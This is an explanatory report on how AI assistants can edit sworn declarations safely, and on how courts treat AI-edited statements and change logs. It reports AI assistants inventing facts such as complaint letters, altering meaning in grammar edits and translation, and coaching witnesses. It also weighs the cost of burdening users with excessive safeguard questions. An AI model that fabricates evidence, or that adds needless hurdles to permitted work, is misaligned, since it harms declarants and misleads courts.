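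Survivor AI, launched in 2025 by Chayn, a nonprofit that supports survivors of gender-based violence, helps people ask online platforms to take down intimate images. According to Rossi and colleagues, it shows users the steps in advance, marks which ones involve a language model, and lets them go at their own pace. Chayn had learned to be careful from an earlier chatbot, which it withdrew in 2020 because many distressed users believed they were talking to a human, despite notices to the contrary. A declarant who makes the same mistake might assume that somebody has checked her statement.

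The assistant shouldn't treat a missing detail as suspicious. *The challenges faced during Home Office interview when seeking asylum* (2023) reports interviews with eight people who had been through the British asylum process. It notes that many factors can prevent applicants from disclosing everything in a first interview, and that officials often challenge accounts for apparent inconsistencies. An applicant therefore has a painful choice between describing an event before she is ready and explaining later why she left it out. The assistant should accept "I'm not ready to answer" as a reply to any placeholder. It can then say, once, that the omission might matter and that a legal adviser could help her decide.

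A survivor may also object to keeping a record of her edits. Some participants in the study of technology-facilitated abuse hesitated to follow advice because they feared retaliation. An abusive partner who reads a survivor's phone could find a change log as easily as a text message. She should know that the log exists and be able to move it to a safer device.

### Limited literacy or English

A table of old and new wording is useful to someone who reads easily, but anyone else gets another page of difficult English, and saying "yes" is the quickest way to get past it. The assistant should ask short questions about one fact at a time, such as "Did you send the manager a letter?" It can ask aloud and accept a spoken answer. Reading out the whole statement at once is much less likely to work, as Christianson's listeners showed.

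Lauritsen and Westermann suggest that their chatbot could ask in several languages whether the user is comfortable in English, and switch if not. This would let declarants give their account in the language they remember it in. But translation is also a form of editing, and Techdirt's *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation* describes an Afghan woman's asylum statement in which an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". Changing "I was threatened" to "we were threatened", for example, alters who the victim was. The woman may have had no way to see the tool's change in the English text.

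The assistant should keep the original account as the first draft and compare the English version with it, claim by claim. It can translate the English back for the declarant to confirm, but the same model may make the same mistake in both directions. Someone who knows both languages should check the final version, and the assistant should tell the declarant this before they sign.

### An intention to lie

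Some declarants will resist the safeguards because they want to include something false. A tenant who invents letters can answer "yes" to every question, and the assistant can't check whether the letters exist. It can only decline to help with a statement it has good reason to think is false, and avoid making the lie easier.

The assistant should ask whether the user sent a written complaint before explaining how much one would help. If it explains first, it tells the user which answer to give.

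A user might say he only spoke to the manager in the hallway, then claim ten minutes later that he wrote three letters. People do find old emails and remember things late, so the assistant shouldn't call him a liar. It can say, "Earlier you told me you only spoke to him. Did you find something in writing?" If he found an email, he can give its date. If he replies that nobody will check, the assistant should leave the letters out and tell him it has done so.

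### "Just put dates in, it's basically true"

Most requests for invented detail probably come from people who don't think of themselves as lying. Suppose the assistant has asked the tenant when the heat failed and when he complained, and he types: "just put dates in, it's basically true". The heat did fail and he did complain, so he regards the dates as a formality. But each date is a separate claim, and he doesn't believe that any particular one is right. The assistant could reply:

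> I can't make up dates for you to swear to, and the landlord's lawyer could check them. You don't need exact dates. Here is what you've told me, in your own words:
>
> "In the winter the heat was out a lot. It was terrible in December. I don't remember January so well. I told the manager a few times, when I caught him in the hallway."
>
> If you'd like to add dates, you could look for any texts you sent about the cold, and the clinic should know when you took your son in. You could also tell me roughly when you first spoke to the manager, and I'll write "around". If you're out of time, you can check this version now.

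He may answer, "before christmas, a monday i think, id just come off nights". The assistant can add this real detail as "The first time was before Christmas, on a Monday I think. I had just come off nights." This wording keeps his doubt, and he can use the night shift to find the date in his work schedule.

The assistant refuses one thing in the first sentence of its reply and uses the rest to help finish the statement. It doesn't mention prison or suggest that he is dishonest, because he hasn't shown any wish to deceive the court about the heat.

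### Developers' guidance on requests like this

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a closely parallel example from the document. A user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee waived by any means, and the model learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

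As in the airline example, the model refuses to invent details, tells the tenant so and offers a choice. The difference is that the tenant would be the one swearing to the dates, whereas in the airline example the model would be telling the lie itself.

The revised Model Spec, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also criticises both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant that typed in "12 December" would make the first mistake, since the tenant wants a declaration that will help him in court. An assistant that quietly wrote "in December" and let him think it had done as he asked would make the second. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports a related rule, under which the model may rely on preferences the user mentioned earlier if it makes those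 assumptions visible and lets the user correct them, as a change log does for edits.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, says that someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want changes to its content. By that standard, the tenant's original rewrite went too far wherever it added facts he hadn't asked for. The constitution also holds a model to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what a user requests, so inventing the letters unprompted would be worse than supplying dates when asked.

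Supplying the dates would still be hard to defend. The request falls under the constitution's rules on avoiding harm, under which Claude should not produce deceptive documents and should give weight to the rule of law. The honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts, and a declaration is the tenant's assertion. The tenant's right to run his own affairs also counts, but a false date in court affects the landlord as well.

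Anthropic wants Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector", which means saying so when it declines part of a task instead of handing over a weaker version without explanation. The reply to the tenant meets this standard. The constitution also discourages excessive warnings, moralising, needless suspicion, and too many clarifying questions on simple tasks. It would therefore support asking about the letters but not about every comma.

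Neither document guarantees that an assistant will behave this way. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. thezvi also complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A harder case would be a tenant who supplies a date himself and adds "I guess". The assistant could write "I think it was 12 December", but it would have to judge whether to also ask why he picked that day.

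### The burden on people without lawyers

The most serious objection to heavy safeguards is that they mainly burden people who can't afford a lawyer. A company's witness tells a lawyer what happened and gets back a careful draft, while a tenant without a lawyer fills out a questionnaire, perhaps on a phone after work. Every extra screen makes it more likely that he will file nothing and lose.

This affects a growing number of people. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) counts 41,377 federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, with a self-represented party in the 2025 fiscal year. That was 62% more than in 2019, while the number of cases with lawyers on both sides fell by 3%. Federal courts hear few disputes about cold flats, so these figures leave out most tenants.

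Heavy safeguards may also fail to protect the people who encounter them. A tenant who dislikes the questions can paste his draft into a tool that doesn't ask any, and his statement will then include the letters and the pneumonia, with no change log. No study shows how many people would do this. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people preferred AI with friction to no AI, but they couldn't switch to another tool.

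The objection is right about a procedure that makes people answer 60 questions regardless of what the assistant changed. It is much weaker against safeguards in general, because an invented fact also does the most harm to people without lawyers. A good lawyer would ask to see the letters before filing the declaration. The tenant has no lawyer to do this, so the landlord's lawyer may be the first to ask for them, in front of a judge. Cohen-Sasson found that AI-flagged complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers, who are the least likely to know what being questioned in court is like.

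The assistant also causes most of the burden itself. It has to ask the tenant about the letters because it added them. If it corrects his grammar, adds no facts he didn't give and keeps his expressions of doubt, he gets a usable draft within seconds and has only a few questions to answer. The most important protection then requires no effort from him, and he has little reason to look for another tool. The assistant can reserve longer questioning for statements where he wants to add something, or where the other side is likely to dispute a particular claim.

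No single product can stop a tenant who insists on made-up dates from getting them elsewhere. But a developer that supplied them to keep him as a customer would remove the protection for everyone who thought the assistant was only tidying their draft.

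## Do courts accept AI-edited statements, and who may see the record of edits?

Suppose the tenant has used all four safeguards. The assistant rewrote his draft as "The heating often failed that winter. I complained to the manager several times. My son became ill." The assistant added no facts, and the tenant approved every edit and confirmed every claim. He also has a complete change log.

The rules in New South Wales would still forbid this statement. It is unclear whether English courts would accept it, and a pending reform could make that less likely. Courts in Singapore and Victoria, and most American courts, would probably accept it. In any of these places, the log of edits could help or hurt the tenant, depending on what it contains and whether the landlord's lawyer gets to read it.

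### New South Wales bans the edit

The strictest rule is Practice Note SC Gen 23 of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, which the court amended in January 2025 before it took effect on 3 February. According to By Lawyers, an Australian publisher of legal guides, the note forbids using generative AI to generate the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references, and the District Court adopted it from the same date. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2025) extended the note and any future amendments to all Local Court proceedings from 12 January 2026. The Local Court hears smaller claims, so the ban now reaches many more people without lawyers.

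The state's Land and Environment Court has a similar note, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (NSW Department of Communities and Justice, 2025). Like SC Gen 23, it bars generative AI from altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or "otherwise rephrasing" a witness's written evidence. The assistant rephrased all three of the tenant's sentences, so the edit breaks the rule even though it kept every fact.

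The parallel note doesn't count software as generative AI if it only corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes, translates or formats, and generates no substantive content. The note also allows people to use AI for work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting a statement, and for chronologies and summaries of documents. In exceptional cases a party can ask the court for leave to use AI on an annexure or exhibit, but the note doesn't provide for such leave for the statement itself.

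An assistant could arguably stay within these exemptions by asking the tenant open questions, letting him type the answers, and correcting only his spelling and grammar. But the grammar exemption is easy to exceed. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, a model asked for a grammar edit reversed a student's comparison, which goes beyond correction.

The tenant's confirmation doesn't cure the breach, because the note restricts what AI may do to the evidence and makes no exception for edits the witness approves. His "yes" shows that he believes the claim, but not that he would have put it that way himself. A judge may learn something from "I told the manager a few times" that is lost in "I complained to the manager several times". The suggestion may also have prompted his approval, which is the worry behind the own-words rule.

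Under the disclosure requirement, each affidavit must state that generative AI was not used to generate its content, including by rephrasing. By Lawyers reports that new court forms carry this wording. If the tenant signs such a form knowing that a chatbot rewrote his sentences, he also swears to something false, even though everything he says about the heat is true. His safest course is to go back to his first draft and correct the spelling.

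### England and Wales: who would have to make the declaration?

England has the own-words rule but no specific ban on AI. In its interim report of 17 February 2026, the Civil Justice Council proposed that a party's lawyer declare in each trial witness statement that nobody had used AI to generate its content. Rephrasing the evidence would count as generating content, as in New South Wales. For statements not meant for trial, the council thought it was enough for a named lawyer to take responsibility.

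The proposal covered only parties with lawyers. The council thought it would be difficult to regulate people who represent themselves, since AI may improve their access to justice and no professional body supervises them. It noted that a declaration might at least alert the court to possible inaccuracies, but that people might ignore the requirement.

Respondents disagreed about whether witness statements needed new rules. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers warned of "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes about how a statement was prepared, according to Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"*. In an update that Reed Smith dates to 30 June 2026, the council said it was still considering whether statements of truth, disclosure obligations and cross-examination already gave enough protection, as quoted in Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal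 courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026).

Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) dates the final report to 29 October 2026. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that it moves the declaration from the lawyer to the witness, who would have to state that AI has not "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) adds that this would apply whether or not the party has a lawyer, so the tenant would have to make the declaration too. The council also wants urgent work on guidance for people in his position.

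None of this is in force. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee still has to consider it, and Gowling WLG thinks changes could be made in the April rules update.

Much will depend on the verbs "generate" and "influence". Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) quotes the council's definitions. AI "generates" substantive content if it produces or modifies that content, even unintentionally. It "influences" content if it affects the "selection, analysis, development or evaluation" of that content without producing it. The tenant could argue that his assistant changed only the wording, not the substance. But Gowling WLG reads "generated" as covering any drafting that an AI suggests in place of the witness's own words, and on that reading he couldn't sign the declaration.

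The word "influenced" could cover the safeguards themselves. Lewis Silkin warns that it might cover even a sensible step such as putting raw evidence into chronological order. On the same reading, it might cover a placeholder, which prompts the tenant to say how he complained, and line-by-line confirmation, which asks him to evaluate each claim. An assistant that asked careful questions could then "influence" a statement more than one that only fixed the commas. The council recommends that the rules identify which activities can influence content, so the committee could exempt neutral questions.

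Checking the final text of a statement wouldn't show how an AI assistant had shaped it. The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* describes a hypothetical employee who gives an assistant notes about a failed software project. Even if the employee supplied all the facts, the assistant may have chosen which events to stress or made one event sound like the cause of another.

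The rule would also be hard to enforce. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* expresses doubt that people or software can reliably identify AI use without an admission, an audit trail or some obvious sign. The rule would therefore discourage declarants from keeping a change log, since the log would make a breach easy to prove and pasting in a clean draft from a chat window leaves little trace.

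### Courts that rely on the signer

Singapore's courts don't prohibit using AI to prepare court documents. According to the Civil Justice Council, the courts' guidance stresses accuracy and requires no advance declaration, although the court may ask a user to declare that they complied with it. The Singapore guide allows AI to produce a first draft of an affidavit but not to fabricate, embellish, strengthen or dilute evidence. The tenant's modest rewrite would probably be acceptable under this rule, but the earlier one with the invented letters would not.

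In its 2024 guidelines, the Supreme Court of Victoria calls for particular caution when people use AI to prepare affidavits and witness statements. It leaves the witness to make sure the final document reflects their own knowledge and words, and encourages litigants without lawyers to name any AI tool they used. A log would be good evidence that the tenant had taken that care. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI* recommends reforming these guidelines, partly to give people clearer direction on preparing documents with AI.

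The United States has no single rule on AI-edited statements. American practice already lets lawyers suggest wording to a witness, and the main check on a declaration is the signer's liability for perjury. Individual courts and judges have added disclosure rules. The Civil Justice Council cites a local rule in the Northern District of Texas that requires disclosure on the first page of a brief prepared with generative AI, but that rule wouldn't cover a declaration. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania requires disclosure for any "paper filed with the Court", including those filed by people without lawyers. Filers must identify the tool, explain how they used it and say exactly which portions it generated. A declarant could answer those questions in minutes from a change log, but would have to guess from the final text alone.

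| Where | Would the tenant's rewrite be allowed? | What would he have to disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | No | That generative AI was not used to generate or rephrase the content |
| England, current rules | Doubtful, because of the own-words rule | No general AI declaration |
| England, proposed rules | Probably not | That AI did not generate or influence the substance |
| Singapore | Probably | Compliance with the guidance, if the court asks |
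| Victoria | Probably, if it reflects his knowledge and words | The AI tool, as encouraged practice |
| United States | Usually | Depends on the court and the judge |

### *R v FGD*: a witness's AI record reaches the court

Courts have also begun to deal with the records that AI leaves behind. *R v FGD*, which the Court of Appeal decided on 4 June 2026, arose from an English rape trial in which the complainant was the only prosecution witness. During cross-examination, defence counsel asked where the complainant had been at a certain time. The complainant went home and found screenshots that might answer the question. The defence then asked to see the whole phone, and the trial judge ordered a full download.

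The download included two documents that summarised the complainant's account of the night and set out 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. The complainant explained that they had used AI to prepare for court. According to the introduction, the documents would show "how strong and consistent your account actually is".

The trial judge called this coaching, decided that a fair trial was impossible and halted the case. On appeal, the prosecution didn't dispute that the documents amounted to some form of forbidden coaching. The Court of Appeal confirmed that nobody may coach a witness on their evidence "by any means". It relied on a 2005 decision, *R v Momodou and Limani*, where the court explained that even an honest witness may unknowingly shift the emphasis of their account after training.

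The court nevertheless reversed the ruling and ordered a retrial. Halting a prosecution is a last resort, and the trial judge hadn't explained why the ordinary trial process couldn't deal with the problem. The complainant's main evidence was a recorded police interview, apparently given years before the AI sessions, so the jury would only have to compare the answers in cross-examination with the AI's suggestions.

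The court then pointed out that witness coaching usually happens in private, so nobody can discover exactly what the coach said. In this case, the AI's contribution was fully recorded, and the lawyers could put all of it before the jury or agree on a summary.

*R v FGD* concerned preparation for oral evidence, so it doesn't decide whether a witness may use AI to edit a statement. But the law firm Dechert says the coaching ban applies equally in civil cases, and the Civil Justice Council's final report compares AI that generates or influences a statement to witness coaching. The court's two reasons for letting the trial continue suggest what a declarant should keep. The tenant's untouched first draft could serve as an account from before the AI's involvement, as the police interview did in *R v FGD*. A full log would let the court see what the assistant proposed.

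The court in *R v FGD* had the AI's answers but didn't know what the complainant had typed to get them. A log of edits alone would have the same gap, so it should also include the tenant's requests. "I complained to the manager several times" looks innocent beside the tenant's draft, but a judge might read it differently if the tenant had asked the assistant to make the landlord look as bad as possible.

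The Court of Appeal was concerned about how intrusive the order for the complainant's phone had been, and warned that using AI could expose complainants in sexual cases to wider searches of their online activity. It said that all witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from preparing their evidence with AI, and that in an extreme case a court might have to consider excluding the evidence.

### Can the other side demand the chat?

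Two American trial courts reached different answers in February 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, a man charged with fraud in New York had used Anthropic's Claude to work out his defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that the prosecution could use the documents. Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between client and lawyer, didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass on users' data. The work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, didn't apply either, because his lawyers hadn't directed him to do the work.

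In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employer sought ChatGPT material from a former employee who was suing it without a lawyer. A magistrate judge in Michigan denied the request. He treated the material as work product and held that typing into ChatGPT didn't waive the protection, because the program is a tool rather than a person and using it doesn't disclose anything to an opponent.

The litigants' different positions explain much of this. In federal civil cases, work-product protection covers what a party prepares for trial, and a party without a lawyer has to do all of that preparation personally. The tenant is therefore closer to the plaintiff in *Warner*. His neighbour, who signs a supporting declaration but isn't a party, would have a weaker claim to protection. Neither ruling binds other courts or involves a record of edits to a sworn statement, and state courts, which hear many housing disputes,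 have their own rules.

Work-product protection also has limits. An opponent may still obtain factual material by showing a substantial need for it and no ready way to get its equivalent elsewhere. If the tenant relies on part of the log, such as the page where he rejected the invented letters, a judge may well order him to produce whatever else is needed to understand it fairly, including the page where he asked for those letters.

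Deleting the log of edits is risky because a party to a US federal case must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once a lawsuit is foreseeable, and a judge can impose penalties if those records are lost. An assistant that offers a "delete history" button beside a declaration should warn the user of this risk.

### California makes the police keep the first draft

California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets rules for police reports written with AI, while private declarants have to work out their own. A report written wholly or partly with AI must include a disclosure that AI was used and the name of the program. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies the person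 who used the AI and any recordings the AI drew on.

This lets a defence lawyer compare the draft from a tool like Draft One with the version the officer signed. If the draft already contained "there were no obstructions to my view", the lawyer can ask whether the officer ever said that and use the audit trail to see where to look for the source.

The statute also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement. This is fair, because a lawyer could otherwise treat words that the software wrote and the officer removed as a change of story. Private declarants have no equivalent protection, so the tenant's log should label every proposal as the assistant's and keep it separate from what he typed. Then nobody can present the assistant's phrase "my repeated written complaints" as something he once claimed.

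The California law requires police to keep the AI's first draft, but an officer normally has no written account from before it. The tenant wrote his own draft first, and it is more valuable than the AI's because it shows what he said before the assistant suggested anything.

### How a change log can defend or damage a declarant

In *Godwin v. Godwin*, the judge treated two witnesses' evidence with caution after they tidied their statements with ChatGPT and didn't produce their first drafts. The case was a dispute between two people without lawyers over what should happen to a body after death. The witnesses, the defendant and his former wife, said that they had each written a first draft and that ChatGPT hadn't added, removed or rearranged any words. In remarks quoted by Doughty Street Chambers, the judge noted that he hadn't been given those drafts. He also saw no good reason for two capable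 people to use ChatGPT when their word processors could check spelling, and he found it odd that they called it a "digital assistant", a phrase he thought ChatGPT might have supplied.

If their account was accurate, the original files and a list of edits could have proved it. The judge would still have had other concerns, such as the choice of phrase, but he wouldn't have had to take the claim on trust. QLS Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026) similarly advises Queensland lawyers to keep the first draft in case they need to show that tidying it up introduced no fabrication.

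A record of how a witness used AI is more reliable than the witness's memory. Ashurst, a law firm, cites *Matter of Weber*, in which an expert witness couldn't recall the prompts he had given an AI tool, which undermined his evidence. The firm suggests asking witnesses in cross-examination whether and how they used AI. The tenant may be asked this a year after his chat with the assistant.

But a record of edits can be embarrassing. In *Cornwall Council v M*, a 2026 English family case that Lewis Silkin describes, an expert said she had used AI as an administrative tool and had checked everything. Her evidence contained errors and leftover remarks from the AI, including one that a version was "more likely to withstand cross-examination". Partly for this reason, the court felt unable to give her evidence significant weight. A declarant's log would look just as bad if the assistant had filled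 it with advice on how to win. Deleting that advice later would make the log misleading, so the assistant shouldn't give it.

The same entry can also support either side:

| Entry in the log | How the tenant could use it | How the landlord's lawyer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| He refused "written complaints" | He read closely and rejected a false claim | If he later swears that he wrote letters, he has changed his story |
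| He answered "unsure" about January | He didn't claim more than he remembered | The heat may have worked in January |
| He confirmed 60 claims in 90 seconds | Little | He clicked through without reading |
| He asked for a "stronger" statement | The assistant proposed the additions, and he removed them | He wanted to exaggerate |

Some of this damage is deserved. If the tenant can't remember January, the court should know, and his statement should already say so. The log damages his case most where it contradicts what he swore, so it is useful to the court as well as to the landlord. Of these entries, an assistant can do most to prevent the one about 60 claims in 90 seconds, by asking about fewer claims and giving him time to answer.

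The tenant's chat may contain private material that isn't needed to check an edit, such as his son's medical history, a plan to move out or guesses about the landlord's motives. The assistant can help limit what is disclosed by storing the log as a separate file with only the first draft, the requests for edits, the proposed changes and his decisions. A court could still order him to produce the rest of the chat, but he could offer the narrower log first. In *R v FGD*, the Court of Appeal heard that the order to download the entire phone was made partly because the complainant had produced screenshots late and piecemeal.
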